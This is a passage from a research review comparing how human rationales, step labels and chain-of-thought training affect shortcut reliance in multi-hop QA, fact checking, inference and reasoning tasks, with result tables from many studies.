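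Either position bias or the number of relation labels could account for all of the −7.3, or two large contributions could partly cancel each other. Even reweighting the questions, which holds the models fixed, doesn't establish how much the mix of question types contributes. Giving 2WikiMultiHopQA the mix of HotpotQA-small removes about 43 per cent of the gap, while giving HotpotQA-small the mix of 2WikiMultiHopQA widens it by about 18 per cent. The results differ because comparison questions are different in the two datasets.

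The seven rows are also not independent causes. The small training set and the thousands of relation labels probably made triple prediction so poor, so counting all three as separate causes would count the same influence more than once. The templates produced both the fixed set of relations and many of the answers in first sentences. Some differences may also matter only in combination. For example, a large number of relation labels might do no harm with 167,454 training questions.

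The five versions of each debiased set can't show which difference is responsible, because the two datasets differ in the same seven ways in every version. Lai and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the share of shortcut questions. They also trained each model five times, so they could compare the change in its score with the variation between runs. Nobody has yet tested step labels on these two datasets by varying one difference at a time, so we don't know whether position bias, training size or the quality of the triples explains the disagreement.

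## Results in fact checking, reading and inference tasks

Some experiments on other tasks are relevant to two of these explanations because they vary the size of the training set or the strength of the shortcut while keeping the task the same. Results on other tasks are as mixed as those on multi-hop questions. Training on human rationales made some models lose more accuracy when researchers inserted misleading sentences, but it made others rely less on shortcuts researchers had planted in the training data.

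### Misleading sentences in the text

Chen and colleagues tested extracted rationales on five datasets, three of which allow a comparison between training with and without human rationale labels. The model must decide whether a passage supports or refutes a claim in FEVER, decide whether a proposed answer to a question is right in MultiRC, and find the phrase in a passage that answers a question in SQuAD. FEVER and MultiRC include sentences that people marked as evidence. For SQuAD, the researchers used the sentence that contains the answer, which adds very little information because the answer label already shows where the answer is. The other two datasets, of beer and hotel reviews, had no human rationales to train on.

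The researchers compared BERT-based select-then-predict models, which answer only from the text they select, with models that read the full text. They trained each kind with and without an added loss on the human rationales.

At test time, they added one sentence to each passage. A string of random words or an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia lowered scores by only about 1 to 2 points. The strongest attack used an altered copy of the claim or question. For the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married", they added "Jason Bourne was unmarried". For a question about where Super Bowl 50 took place, they added "The Champ Bowl 40 took place in Chicago". Like Jiang and Bansal's decoys, these sentences target word matching.

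The table shows accuracy for FEVER and MultiRC and F1 for SQuAD. The scores with an added sentence are averages over placing it at the start and at the end of the passage.

| Dataset | Model | Training | Original score | With added sentence | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Select-then-predict | Answers only | 87.8 | 82.6 | 5.2 |
| | | + rationales | 90.2 | 81.4 | 8.8 |
| | Full-text | Answers only | 90.7 | 77.9 | 12.8 |
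| | | + rationales | 91.9 | 77.1 | 14.8 |
| MultiRC | Select-then-predict | Answers only | 65.4 | 63.6 | 1.8 |
| | | + rationales | 68.7 | 63.7 | 5.0 |
| | Full-text | Answers only | 70.7 | 63.0 | 7.7 |
| | | + rationales | 71.5 | 64.0 | 7.5 |
| SQuAD | Select-then-predict | Answers only | 77.1 | 56.5 | 20.6 |
| | | + rationales | 86.5 | 56.5 | 30.0 |
| | Full-text | Answers only | 87.2 | 59.1 | 28.1 |
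| | | + rationales | 87.0 | 57.3 | 29.7 |

Human rationales increased the select-then-predict model's drop on all three datasets, giving supervision effects of −3.6, −3.2 and −9.4 points. But the versions with and without rationale supervision scored almost the same when a misleading sentence was present. On SQuAD both scored 56.5, and on MultiRC the supervised version scored 0.1 points higher, so the larger drops on these two datasets come entirely from better starting scores. On FEVER, the supervised version scored 1.2 points lower. The rationales therefore improved accuracy on ordinary text, but the improvement disappeared when a misleading sentence was present.

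For the full-text model, rationales increased the drop on two datasets and left it almost unchanged on MultiRC. The final scores changed by between −1.8 and +1.0 points. These differences are small, and the published scores have no error ranges.

On FEVER, the choice of model mattered more than the labels. With answer-only training, the select-then-predict model ended 4.7 points above the full-text model. It can ignore a misleading sentence by not selecting it, but this protection fails when the sentence looks relevant. In hotel reviews with "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean" added, a select-then-predict model trained to judge cleanliness selected the adjective 98.5 per cent of the time. Under the full set of attacks on hotel reviews, it lost 34.8 points, compared with 20.2 for the full-text model.

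### Why better evidence selection did not help

Chen and colleagues measure how well a model avoids the added text using the attack capture rate, the share of that text that the model includes in its rationale. When a model selects whole sentences, this is how often it selects the added one.

On MultiRC, training with human rationales made the select-then-predict model better at finding the right evidence but also more likely to select the misleading sentence. The overlap between its selections and the human ones rose from 15.8 to 36.1 F1 on unaltered passages, while its capture rate rose from 35.8 to 58.7 per cent. A plausible reason is that evidence for a claim usually shares words with it, so a model can learn to imitate the human selections partly by matching words. Such a model would tend to select an altered copy of the claim because the two share so many words.

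The results for FEVER show how these two effects combined. The table covers the select-then-predict model when the misleading sentence comes first in the passage:

| What the model selected | Answers only: share of cases | Answers only: accuracy | + rationales: share of cases | + rationales: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human evidence, without the added sentence | 32% | 91.1 | 11% | 92.4 |
| Both | 34% | 83.3 | 77% | 85.5 |
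| The added sentence, without the human evidence | 22% | 73.6 | 12% | 74.1 |
| Neither | 12% | 77.7 | Under 1% | 68.0 |

The supervised version found the human evidence in 88 per cent of cases, compared with 66 for the answer-only version, but it also selected the added sentence in 88 per cent, compared with 56. The effects of these changes on accuracy cancel out. If the answer-only version had made its selections in the same proportions as the supervised version and kept its own accuracy in each row, it would still have scored 83.0 per cent. The supervised version scored 84.9 in this position, although its average over both positions is lower.

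The position of the added sentence also had a large effect on SQuAD. The same kind of misleading sentence reduced the answer-only select-then-predict model's F1 from 77.1 to 40.9 when added at the start of the passage, but only to 72.1 when added at the end. Although the attack was designed to test word matching, its result also depends heavily on position bias. Adding sentences only at the end would have made the model look fairly robust.

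The researchers also tried training models to leave out inserted text. They put two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and added a loss that penalises the model for selecting them. This is a form of intermediate supervision, with labels for what the model should not use. The labels need no human annotation, and the random sentences do not resemble the misleading ones in the test.

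| Select-then-predict model | FEVER: drop before | FEVER: drop after | MultiRC: drop before | MultiRC: drop after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 5.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| + human rationales | 8.8 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 4.6 |

The method also raised the supervised version's final scores, from 81.4 to 86.1 on FEVER and from 63.7 to 65.7 on MultiRC. On FEVER, that version selected the human evidence without the misleading sentence in 63.5 per cent of cases, up from 11.3. But the supervision effect of the human rationales stayed negative on both datasets. By contrast, step labels became clearly useful to Jiang and Bansal's two-hop model once its training data contained decoys. The results may differ because random Wikipedia sentences, unlike those decoys, leave word matching as useful as before.

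Later work on rationales is consistent with the capture rates. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, searched for words that change a model's rationale without changing its answer. They found that training on human rationales did not stop models from selecting those words.

### Free-text rationales and the amount of training data

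Ross and colleagues varied the number of training examples within each dataset, so their experiment is better for studying training size than a comparison between two datasets. They trained over 700 models, starting from six pretrained language models in the T5, BART and GPT-2 families that had 140 to 774 million parameters. They repeated each setting with five or ten random seeds.

One task was natural language inference, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. In one example, the premise is that a couple is playing in the tide with their young son, and the hypothesis is that the family is sitting down for dinner. The human rationale is that they can't do both at once. The other task was answering five-option commonsense questions, such as where to get a dog if you don't have one.

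Both datasets contain words that hint at the answer. In SNLI, the inference dataset, "sleeping", "nobody" and "cat" are associated with contradiction, and "outside" with a hypothesis that follows. The researchers collected test questions where such words point to the wrong answer. For inference, they also used three existing tests:

- **Hypothesis-only failures** are SNLI questions that a model had answered wrongly when it saw only the hypothesis.
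- **HANS** is the set of sentence pairs with shared words that McCoy and colleagues used.
- **Edited pairs** are examples that people changed so that the correct label changes too.

For the BART and GPT-2 models, rationales tended to improve robustness on inference when training data was scarce. With more data, all of these models except BART-large did worse with rationales on the misleading-word questions and the hypothesis-only failures. Results were less consistent for the T5 models, where rationales lowered HANS scores at every training size but improved some of the other measures for T5-large. Within each family, the larger model usually gained more or lost less.

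Results on commonsense questions were weaker and more mixed. Most gains on the misleading-word questions were no larger than the standard error. With all 7,598 training examples, rationales tended to reduce robustness for the smaller models and both T5 models, but generally improved it for BART-large and GPT-2-large. The inference experiments used up to 100,000 examples, so how much data counts as plenty depends on the task.

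The researchers suggest that rationales may have a larger effect when the training data contains more shortcuts. They looked for statistically significant hints, meaning any word or other feature whose association with an answer has a z-score above 2, and counted 3,496 in the SNLI training set and only 43 in the commonsense one. These counts exaggerate the difference because the z-score for an association of fixed strength grows with the square root of the number of examples. SNLI has about 72 times as many training examples, so an equally strong hint would have a z-score roughly 8.5 times as high. SNLI's strongest hint, heavy word overlap between premise and hypothesis, still stands out after this correction. Its z-score is 140, compared with 3.5 for the strongest hint in the commonsense data.

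To check whether the content of the rationales mattered, the researchers also trained models on shuffled rationales, which no longer explained the examples they accompanied. The table shows the results for BART-large with 1,000 training examples:

| Inference test | Accuracy without rationales | Change with correct rationales | Change with shuffled rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test questions | 84.62 | +1.05 | −0.59 |
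| Misleading-word questions | 73.82 | +2.04 | −2.51 |
| Hypothesis-only failures | 73.68 | +1.56 | −1.81 |
| Edited pairs | 71.20 | +1.75 | −2.11 |
| HANS | 50.18 | +0.44 | +0.86 |

Shuffled rationales made the model worse on every test except HANS, so the benefit of correct rationales came from their content and not just from having more text to predict. The HANS result is hard to interpret because the model scored about as well as guessing. The table also shows that little of the benefit was specific to shortcuts. After subtracting the gain on ordinary questions, correct rationales added only 0.5 to 1.0 points on the misleading-word questions, hypothesis-only failures and edited pairs.

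The type of explanation also mattered. On commonsense questions, BART-large gained 2.2 points on the misleading-word questions when trained on explanations of why the right option was right, but lost 3.7 when trained on explanations of why the others were wrong. Cutting the longer explanations to the same maximum length didn't remove the harm. GPT-2-medium's results depended less on the type of explanation, and it gained most from explanations that covered both.

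Even two tests of robustness on the same task can give different results. Across all models and training sizes, the effect of rationales on HANS had a correlation of only 0.271 with their effect on the edited pairs, so one accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in the other. A study that used only HANS could therefore easily reach a different conclusion from one that used only the edited pairs.

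The pattern for training size is the opposite of that in the two multi-hop datasets, where step labels helped more consistently on the larger one. The large training set is therefore less likely to explain the benefit on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but it still could, because the models and labels were different.

### Training models to attend to the right words

*Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Stacey, Belinkov and Rei, 2021) reports a more favourable result with the same inference dataset and human explanations. It used the explanations to influence which words BERT draws on to choose an answer. If an explanation says that a dog can't be sleeping while it swims, the important words are "dog", "sleeping" and "swims".

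BERT combines information from different words using attention weights, which add up to 1 across the text. Several sets of weights, called heads, work in parallel. The method sets a target weight dᵢ for each word i. If m words are important, each has a target of 1/m and all other words have a target of zero. The training loss is then

L = L_answer + (λ/H) · Σₕ Σᵢ (aₕᵢ − dᵢ)²,

where aₕᵢ is the weight that head h gives to word i at the position BERT uses for its answer, and H is the number of supervised heads. The best results came from supervising three heads in the last layer. Unlike a separate classifier that marks the important words, this loss acts on weights that help to compute the answer. It still leaves room for shortcuts, because the unsupervised heads can attend to anything and the lower layers have already mixed information between words.

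The researchers trained on 550,152 examples and averaged the results over 25 random seeds:

| Test | Accuracy without supervision | Change with supervision |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, ordinary test set | 89.77 | +0.40 |
| SNLI-hard | 79.36 | +0.79 |
| MultiNLI, two test sets from a related dataset | 72.28 and 72.52 | +0.91 and +0.84 |
| HANS | 56.83 | +1.59 |
| ANLI, examples written to be difficult for models | 31.81 | −0.40 |

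SNLI-hard contains the same questions Ross and colleagues used, those that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong. On these questions, attention supervision had a supervision effect of +0.39 points. This effect is small, but with 25 seeds the gains on both SNLI sets are well beyond chance. The gain on HANS is less certain because it was significant only before correction for multiple tests.

Two further results support the idea that the explanations reduced a shortcut. When the researchers shuffled the target weights, accuracy on SNLI-hard fell to 78.84 per cent, below that of the model without supervision. When they supervised all 12 heads, the share of attention on the premise and the marker that follows it rose from 22.9 to 50.9 per cent. A model that puts little attention on the premise is likely to rely on hints in the hypothesis, so this increase is an improvement, though attention weights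 are only a rough guide to what a model uses.

The method of supervision made a large difference. Stacey and colleagues also tested an adapted version of LIREx, an earlier system that generates explanations and uses them to predict the answer. It learned from the same human explanations and raised accuracy on ordinary SNLI questions by 1.02 points, more than attention supervision did. But its gain on SNLI-hard was only 0.03 points, and it lost 0.85 points on MultiNLI. With the same labels, one method therefore reduced the gap between ordinary and hard questions and the other widened it. (LIREx also combines several models and has about four times as many parameters.)

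### Tests on unfamiliar datasets

In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) tested more broadly this approach, which they call explanation regularisation. The method estimates how much each word influenced the model's answer and penalises differences from the words that people marked. The researchers used BigBird, as Ho and colleagues did, and tried three ways to estimate a word's influence and six ways to measure the difference, with three random seeds for each combination.

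For sentiment analysis, they trained on SST, a dataset of short film reviews, and tested on other kinds of review. For inference, they trained on SNLI examples with explanations and tested on MultiNLI. The table gives accuracy for sentiment and F1 for inference. The first two methods use the mean absolute difference, which worked best overall for sentiment, and the third is one of the worst combinations.

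| Test data | No rationales | Influence from gradients | Influence from attention | Influence from a trained extractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, same dataset | 94.2 | 94.1 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| Product reviews | 90.7 | 92.0 | 92.2 | 86.4 |
| Restaurant reviews | 92.1 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 83.6 |
| Long film reviews | 89.8 | 95.5 | 96.2 | 74.7 |
| Inference, same dataset | 76.2 | 78.8 | 76.9 | 69.1 |
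| Inference, MultiNLI | 46.2 | 52.4 | 50.3 | 40.9 |

With gradients or attention, human rationales barely changed accuracy on film reviews, the kind the model had trained on, but improved it on all three unfamiliar kinds. With the trained extractor, the same rationales could seriously reduce accuracy, although the helpful and harmful methods performed almost identically on film reviews. Joshi and colleagues suggest that this extractor did worse because they had not trained it to reflect what the model used.

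These tests show that rationales can help a model handle new data, but they don't isolate a shortcut. Restaurant reviews differ from film reviews in vocabulary, subject and length, so a model might do better on them for many reasons. The researchers also ran tests more like the changed multi-hop questions, using examples that people had edited to change the right answer. On film reviews, the share of cases where the model got the original and every edited version right rose from 73.9 to 81.5 per cent with gradients. On inference, accuracy on the edited examples rose from 43.7 to 52.0 per cent, but the share with every version right rose only from 16.8 to 17.5 per cent, so most of the gain came without consistent answers to related examples.

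The model may also have learned something simpler than reasoning from the labels. For sentiment, the researchers replaced the human rationales with general lists of emotionally charged words and marked those words wherever they appeared. With gradients, the model scored 95.8 on long film reviews, about the same as with human rationales for each example. A word list contains no information about why a particular review is positive, so much of the benefit probably came from learning which words usually matter.

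### Planting a shortcut and changing its strength

Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, directly tested whether explanations help more when a shortcut is strong. They selected training examples so that an irrelevant feature always went with one answer. In one version, every offensive social media post was long and every harmless one was short. They then trained GPT-3 on 1,000 examples, either to give the answer alone or to write an explanation first.

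They measured the drop by training one model on ordinary data and another on data with the planted shortcut, then testing both on the same ordinary questions. The averages below cover four planted features: text length, present-tense verbs, plural nouns, and which of two automatically formed groups of similar texts an example belonged to. The last column shows how strongly the answer-only model's predictions correlated with the planted feature.

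| Task | Drop, answers only | Drop, with explanations | Final accuracy, answers only | Final accuracy, with explanations | Reliance on the feature, answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the more plausible sentence (ComVE) | 5.1 | 3.9 | 91.9 | 91.7 | 0.14 |
| Judging offensive posts (SBIC) | 11.2 | 4.7 | 67.9 | 70.4 | 0.36 |
| Inference (e-SNLI) | 20.3 | 4.9 | 71.4 | 84.4 | 0.49 |
| Checking claims (CREAK) | 15.1 | 6.0 | 69.1 | 79.1 | 0.54 |

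Explanations reduced the average drop on all four tasks. They helped least on ComVE, where the answer-only model had hardly learned the shortcut, which left less room for improvement. They also removed a smaller share of the drop there, about a quarter, compared with between 58 and 76 per cent on the other tasks.

On inference, the researchers also varied how often one of the planted features (the group of similar texts) agreed with the answer. Explanations lowered accuracy by 2.4 points when the feature carried almost no information about the answer, and raised it by 18.6 points when the feature always agreed with the answer. They improved accuracy only when the correlation was above about 0.8.

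This is the clearest evidence that the strength of a shortcut can determine whether intermediate supervision helps, because the task and the model stayed the same. It fits the view that step labels helped more on 2WikiMultiHopQA because position bias was stronger there. But a correlation of 0.8 is very high for a shortcut that arises by accident, and the threshold comes from one feature, one dataset and only 1,000 training examples. Because the training set was so small, the benefit is also consistent with what Ross and colleagues found for small training sets.

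Part of the improvement didn't depend on the explanations' content. On CREAK and e-SNLI, Ludan and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different example that had the same answer. These irrelevant explanations still raised accuracy by 2.9 points on average, compared with 10.3 for the correct ones. They suggest that writing any explanation may distract the model from the shortcut. The replacements could also still contain words typical of the answer, since they came from examples that shared it.

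Smaller models gained less, with the smallest GPT-3 model improving by 1.8 points on average and the largest by 6.9. Small versions of T5 and BART relied less on the planted features when trained on explanations, but their accuracy didn't improve. When there was no planted shortcut, explanations lowered accuracy by an average of 13.2 points for the smallest GPT-3 model and 1.8 for the largest.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, found that training with rationales often lowers accuracy on ordinary tests. They trained LLaMA-2-7B, a later language model, on 18 tasks with rationales written by GPT-3.5. Putting a rationale before the answer greatly improved accuracy in mathematics but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks. The gains were generally larger on harder tasks. They did not test for shortcuts, but a lower starting score can make a drop look smaller. On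 the offensive posts, for example, explanations reduced the drop by 6.5 points but raised final accuracy by only 2.5, because the model trained with explanations had started 4 points lower.

### Comparing the tasks

How closely the answer depends on the rationale only partly explains these differences. Attention supervision, which acts on the computation of the answer, reduced shortcuts, and so did having GPT-3 write its explanation before answering. The models that Ross and colleagues trained wrote the rationale after the answer and often became less robust with more data. But the select-then-predict model depends completely on the sentences it selects, and human rationales increased its drop on all three datasets, probably because it also used word matching to select those sentences.

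The table includes the multi-hop results of Ho and colleagues for comparison.

| Study | Task | Label type | Shortcut test | Effect of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Multi-hop questions | Supporting facts and triples | Added sentences that shift positions | Smaller drop on 2WikiMultiHopQA, inconsistent on HotpotQA-small |
| Chen and colleagues | Fact checking and reading | Evidence sentences | Added sentence that resembles the claim or question | Larger drop in five of six comparisons, with little change in final scores |
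| Ross and colleagues | Inference | Free text after the answer | Misleading words, hypothesis-only failures, HANS, edited pairs | Often helpful with little data and harmful with more, but mixed for T5 |
| Ross and colleagues | Commonsense questions | Free text after the answer | Misleading words | Mixed, with most gains within the margin of error |
| Stacey and colleagues | Inference | Important words, used to guide attention | Hypothesis-only failures, HANS, other datasets | Small gains, except on ANLI |
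| Joshi and colleagues | Sentiment and inference | Important words, used to guide influence on the answer | Unfamiliar datasets and edited examples | Often large gains, but losses with a trained extractor |
| Ludan and colleagues | Four classification tasks | Free text before the answer | Planted features | Smaller average drop on all four, higher final accuracy on three |

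## Chain-of-thought training and step-level rewards in language models

Language models can write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. They write one word or part of a word at a time, and each can depend on everything before it, so the answer can depend on the steps. Step labels should therefore have a better chance of preventing shortcuts than in Ho and colleagues' BigBird model, where nothing made the answer depend on the predicted triples.

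The model can still read the question, though, so it may ignore the steps it has written. Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, give two conditions for written steps to remove a shortcut. The steps must capture the logical structure of the problem, and the question must influence the answer only through the steps. They note that models often break the second condition.

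### Editing a step to see whether the answer changes

Whether a model uses its reasoning steps seems to depend largely on whether it could answer without them. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) used a task that is very hard to do without writing out the steps. The model must track four letters in four numbered boxes through 2 to 24 swaps, writing the new arrangement after each one. Xin replaced one arrangement with a wrong one, let the model continue, and checked whether the remaining steps and the answer followed from the error.

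The table gives results for the Qwen3 models after post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Guessing would be right 4.2 per cent of the time.

| Model size (parameters) | Steps correct up to the edit | Correct answers without steps, four or more swaps | Answer followed the edit | Same, where the model's own steps had been correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 22.5% | 4.3% | 17.8% | 43.5% |
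| 1.7 billion | 93.4% | 5.0% | 85.4% | 86.1% |
| 4 billion | 96.2% | 4.8% | 91.3% | 91.2% |
| 8 billion | 88.8% | 5.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| 14 billion | 99.9% | 3.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% |

The smallest model often failed to follow the edit because it couldn't track the swaps at all. The last column corrects for this, and larger models still relied more on their steps. Across all the models Xin tested, at most 6 per cent of edited solutions recovered from the error and returned to the right arrangement.

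Somov and colleagues found nearly the opposite on short programs, perhaps because Qwen3-235B could work out the output without its written steps. None of the models in Xin's experiment could handle four or more swaps without writing them down. A shortcut in a dataset also gives a model another way to answer, so the strong dependence on written steps in the box task may not hold for datasets with shortcuts.

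Xin compared models before and after general post-training. In models with at least 4 billion parameters, post-training changed reliance on reasoning steps by less than 3 percentage points. The experiment did not compare training on steps with training on answers alone.

### Fine-tuning on written steps

Gui and Ji made that comparison and tested for shortcuts. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on two datasets of yes/no questions. PrOntoQA asks whether a conclusion follows from stated facts and rules, and CLadder asks about cause and effect. On both, a model may answer by using associations between everyday events that it learned in pretraining. The "anti-sense" test sets change or swap the events to create unlikely scenarios, so these associations no longer help.

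The table compares training on answers alone with training on written steps and answers. Each drop is the score on the ordinary test set minus the score on the anti-sense set, in points.

| Dataset | Training examples | Drop, answers only | Drop, with steps | Supervision effect | Anti-sense accuracy, answers only | Anti-sense accuracy, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 100 | 38.3 | 28.8 | 9.5 | 61.5 | 70.8 |
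| | 200 | 37.5 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 75.0 |
| | 90% of the data | 42.0 | 26.0 | 16.0 | 58.0 | 74.0 |
| CLadder | 100 | 7.5 | −0.9 | 8.4 | 60.1 | 68.9 |
| | 200 | 1.6 | −0.2 | 1.8 | 68.9 | 68.9 |
| | 90% of the data | 3.8 | −0.3 | 4.0 | 86.5 | 95.7 |

The supervision effect is positive on both datasets at every training size. On PrOntoQA, all these models scored at least 99.5 per cent on ordinary questions, so the smaller drops come almost entirely from better anti-sense scores. This is good evidence that the steps reduced reliance on familiar events, although a drop of at least 25 points remained. On CLadder, the answer-only model's drops were already small, and much of the benefit with 90 per cent of the data was a general gain in accuracy. Gui and Ji report one score per setting and do not measure variation between training runs.

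The comparison changes two things at once, because the model trained on steps also writes steps during the test. Writing out the steps at test time may alone explain much of the benefit. When Gui and Ji prompted GPT-4o to write its steps, without any fine-tuning, its score on PrOntoQA's anti-sense set rose from 67.0 to 80.3 per cent, while its score on ordinary questions rose only from 85.0 to 86.5 per cent.

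On PrOntoQA, removing the misleading cue worked better than adding reasoning steps. Gui and Ji's own method uses another language model to replace each event with a random letter, in both training and testing. With 90 per cent of the data, this raised the answer-only model's anti-sense score from 58.0 to 91.5 per cent, and written steps then added only 1.5 points. On CLadder, steps helped more, raising the anti-sense score from 86.5 to 95.7 per cent, while the letters raised it to 89.4. With only 100 examples, the letters lowered the answer-only model's ordinary PrOntoQA score by almost 11 points, although Gui and Ji describe such losses as consistently within 3 per cent.

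### Learning from steps but answering directly

In *DAIS*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on steps but had them answer directly in the test, so any gain must come from training. A stronger model wrote reasoning for each training question. Wang and colleagues kept the reasoning if it was consistent and reached the right answer, then usually divided it into two to five sub-questions. Each sub-question after the first included the answers to the earlier ones. The original question remained a separate training example, with only its final answer as the target.

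They tested four Qwen models on four datasets. Two ask whether an event complies with European law, either the privacy regulation GDPR or the AI Act. MedQA contains medical exam questions, and FOLIO contains logic problems. The table gives average accuracy across the four models:

| Training | GDPR | AI Act | MedQA | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 77.2 | 53.1 | 79.1 | 65.8 |
| Reasoning as one text, then the answer | 76.2 | 53.3 | 80.4 | 66.4 |
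| Sub-questions without the earlier answers | 71.4 | 48.9 | 78.5 | 65.5 |
| Sub-questions with the earlier answers | 79.9 | 58.9 | 81.5 | 68.4 |

Sub-questions gave the best average on every dataset when they came with the earlier answers, but without those answers they lowered every average below that of answer-only training. Ho and colleagues had recommended replacing triples with sub-questions, but these results suggest that sub-questions may help only if the training also shows how one step leads to the next.

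Wang and colleagues tested this by supplying earlier answers that didn't match the question. On the AI Act dataset, Qwen2.5-7B scored 48.6 per cent with the right earlier answers and 40.0 with mismatched ones, close to its 40.4 under answer-only training. A control trained on text of matched length scored 44.0, so length doesn't explain the whole gain. The evidence is weaker for Qwen3-4B on MedQA, where the length control scored 76.6 and the full method 76.9. Some of the paper's Qwen3-4B scores are also inconsistent. The model's MedQA score for sub-questions without earlier answers is 75.0 in the main results but 57.4 in the comparison of controls.

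All these scores measure accuracy on ordinary test questions. Wang and colleagues did not test their models on data where a known shortcut fails, so the higher accuracy could come partly from better use of shortcuts.

### Claims about shortcuts without a test of step labels

Papers that aim to reduce shortcuts don't always test whether step labels do so. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) studies small models that learn from reasoning written by a large one. If that reasoning doesn't support the answer, the small model may learn to connect the question directly to the answer. To reduce this risk, the method trains the small model to answer after correct reasoning and to rewrite incorrect reasoning. It also gives less weight to examples whose reasoning or answer the model predicts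 poorly.

The training data came from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 difficult tasks, and the test data came from held-out questions in it and four other datasets. Every trained model in the main comparison learned from written reasoning, so the results can't show what the reasoning adds to answer-only training. How the new method compared with its strongest rival also depended on the dataset. With Mistral-7B, the new method scored 4.7 points higher on BIG-Bench Hard but 6.9 points lower on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

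The evidence about shortcuts comes from ChatGPT and GPT-4, which judged whether the model's reasoning supported its answers. They judged that it did in 81.2 per cent of cases, compared with 74.2 per cent after ordinary training on written reasoning. But Somov and colleagues' edits showed that such agreement is poor evidence that the answers depend on the reasoning.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, test for shortcuts using three artificial datasets. In one, the true rule is that two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut is to check whether the first number is at least 5. The shortcut rule governs 70 per cent of the training examples. Their method reduces the influence of a training example if the change it would make to the model's parameters would not improve performance on a separate validation set, or would come mostly from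 the answer and not from the steps.

On questions where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, this raised accuracy on all three datasets:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3.2% | 95.8% |
| Financial rules | 28.6% | 78.8% |
| Cause and effect | 26.4% | 89.0% |

These gains are weak evidence about the effect of step labels, because Cao and colleagues did not compare training with and without steps. Their method also learns from a validation set that follows only the true rule, which gives it information that ordinary training lacks. The model is small, with 3.2 million parameters. On questions where the shortcut fails, the paper's main results give an average of 87.9 per cent, but its search over settings gives 74.2 per cent for the same settings.

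### Reasoning in hidden states

Some language models reason without writing their steps. They feed their internal state back in as the next input several times before writing an answer. Training can still supervise these hidden steps, for example by requiring each state to contain enough information to reconstruct a written step.

Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared four latent reasoning methods in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* Coconut and CODI place few direct constraints on the hidden steps, while SIM-CoT and CoLaR match them closely to written reasoning. The two datasets were GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and ProsQA, which gives rules about made-up categories, such as "Every sterpus is a zumpus", and asks which of two categories someone belongs to.

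After the hidden reasoning had finished, Cui and colleagues added random noise to the hidden state. By their figures, the noise was about 100 times as large as the state itself. If the answer depends on the hidden steps, accuracy should collapse, so here a large drop is the favourable result. The table gives accuracy for models based on Llama-3.2-1B:

| Method | Supervision of hidden steps | GSM8K | GSM8K with noise | ProsQA | ProsQA with noise |
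|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | Weak | 37.0 | 20.6 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| CODI | Weak | 55.6 | 27.5 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| SIM-CoT | Strong | 56.0 | 10.1 | 100.0 | 97.6 |
| CoLaR | Strong | 25.2 | 3.3 | 98.2 | 60.9 |
| Ordinary written steps | – | 61.7 | 0.0 | 90.6 | 0.4 |

Cui and colleagues conclude that stronger supervision reduces shortcuts, but in their results the effect of step labels again varied with the dataset. The best comparison is between CODI and SIM-CoT, because the version of SIM-CoT they tested is CODI with an added loss for reconstructing the written steps. On GSM8K, the two were equally accurate before noise was added, but SIM-CoT lost far more accuracy afterwards, so its answers depended more on the hidden steps. On ProsQA, the extra supervision made almost no difference.

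The result also varied with the underlying model. With GPT-2, an older language model, noise reduced CODI's GSM8K score from 43.6 to 8.9 and SIM-CoT's from 42.2 to 7.1, nearly the same drop. Weakly supervised Coconut fell from 34.1 to 3.8, keeping a smaller share of its accuracy than either strongly supervised method.

Only CoLaR's ProsQA score fell close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but CoLaR was also the least accurate method on GSM8K. When Cui and colleagues removed the hidden steps altogether, CoLaR again dropped to about chance on ProsQA, and the other methods' scores hardly changed.

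The noise can also disrupt more than the reasoning. With ordinary written steps, accuracy on ProsQA fell to 0.4 per cent, far below chance for two options. The model had probably stopped giving either option, so the drop may reflect broken output rather than dependence on the steps. Scores that stayed high despite the noise are easier to interpret, because those models clearly did not depend on the final hidden state. They may have used a shortcut or worked out the answer directly from the question. None of the four methods is an answer-only baseline, because even Coconut and CODI learn partly from written steps.

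### Learning a search procedure for mazes

A model can also learn the required steps and use them, yet do worse on new problems. *When Intermediate Supervision Doesn't Help* studies this in mazes with recurrent convolutional networks, which process an image repeatedly with the same layers. The researchers trained some networks to follow search strategies based on standard algorithms and others only to produce the solution.

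*When Intermediate Supervision Doesn't Help* reports that the networks reproduced the strategies in the test, but in every test of generalisation they did worse than the networks trained only on solutions. Their performance collapsed on mazes with a different structure. The paper suggests that making a network follow a readable procedure may limit its flexibility.

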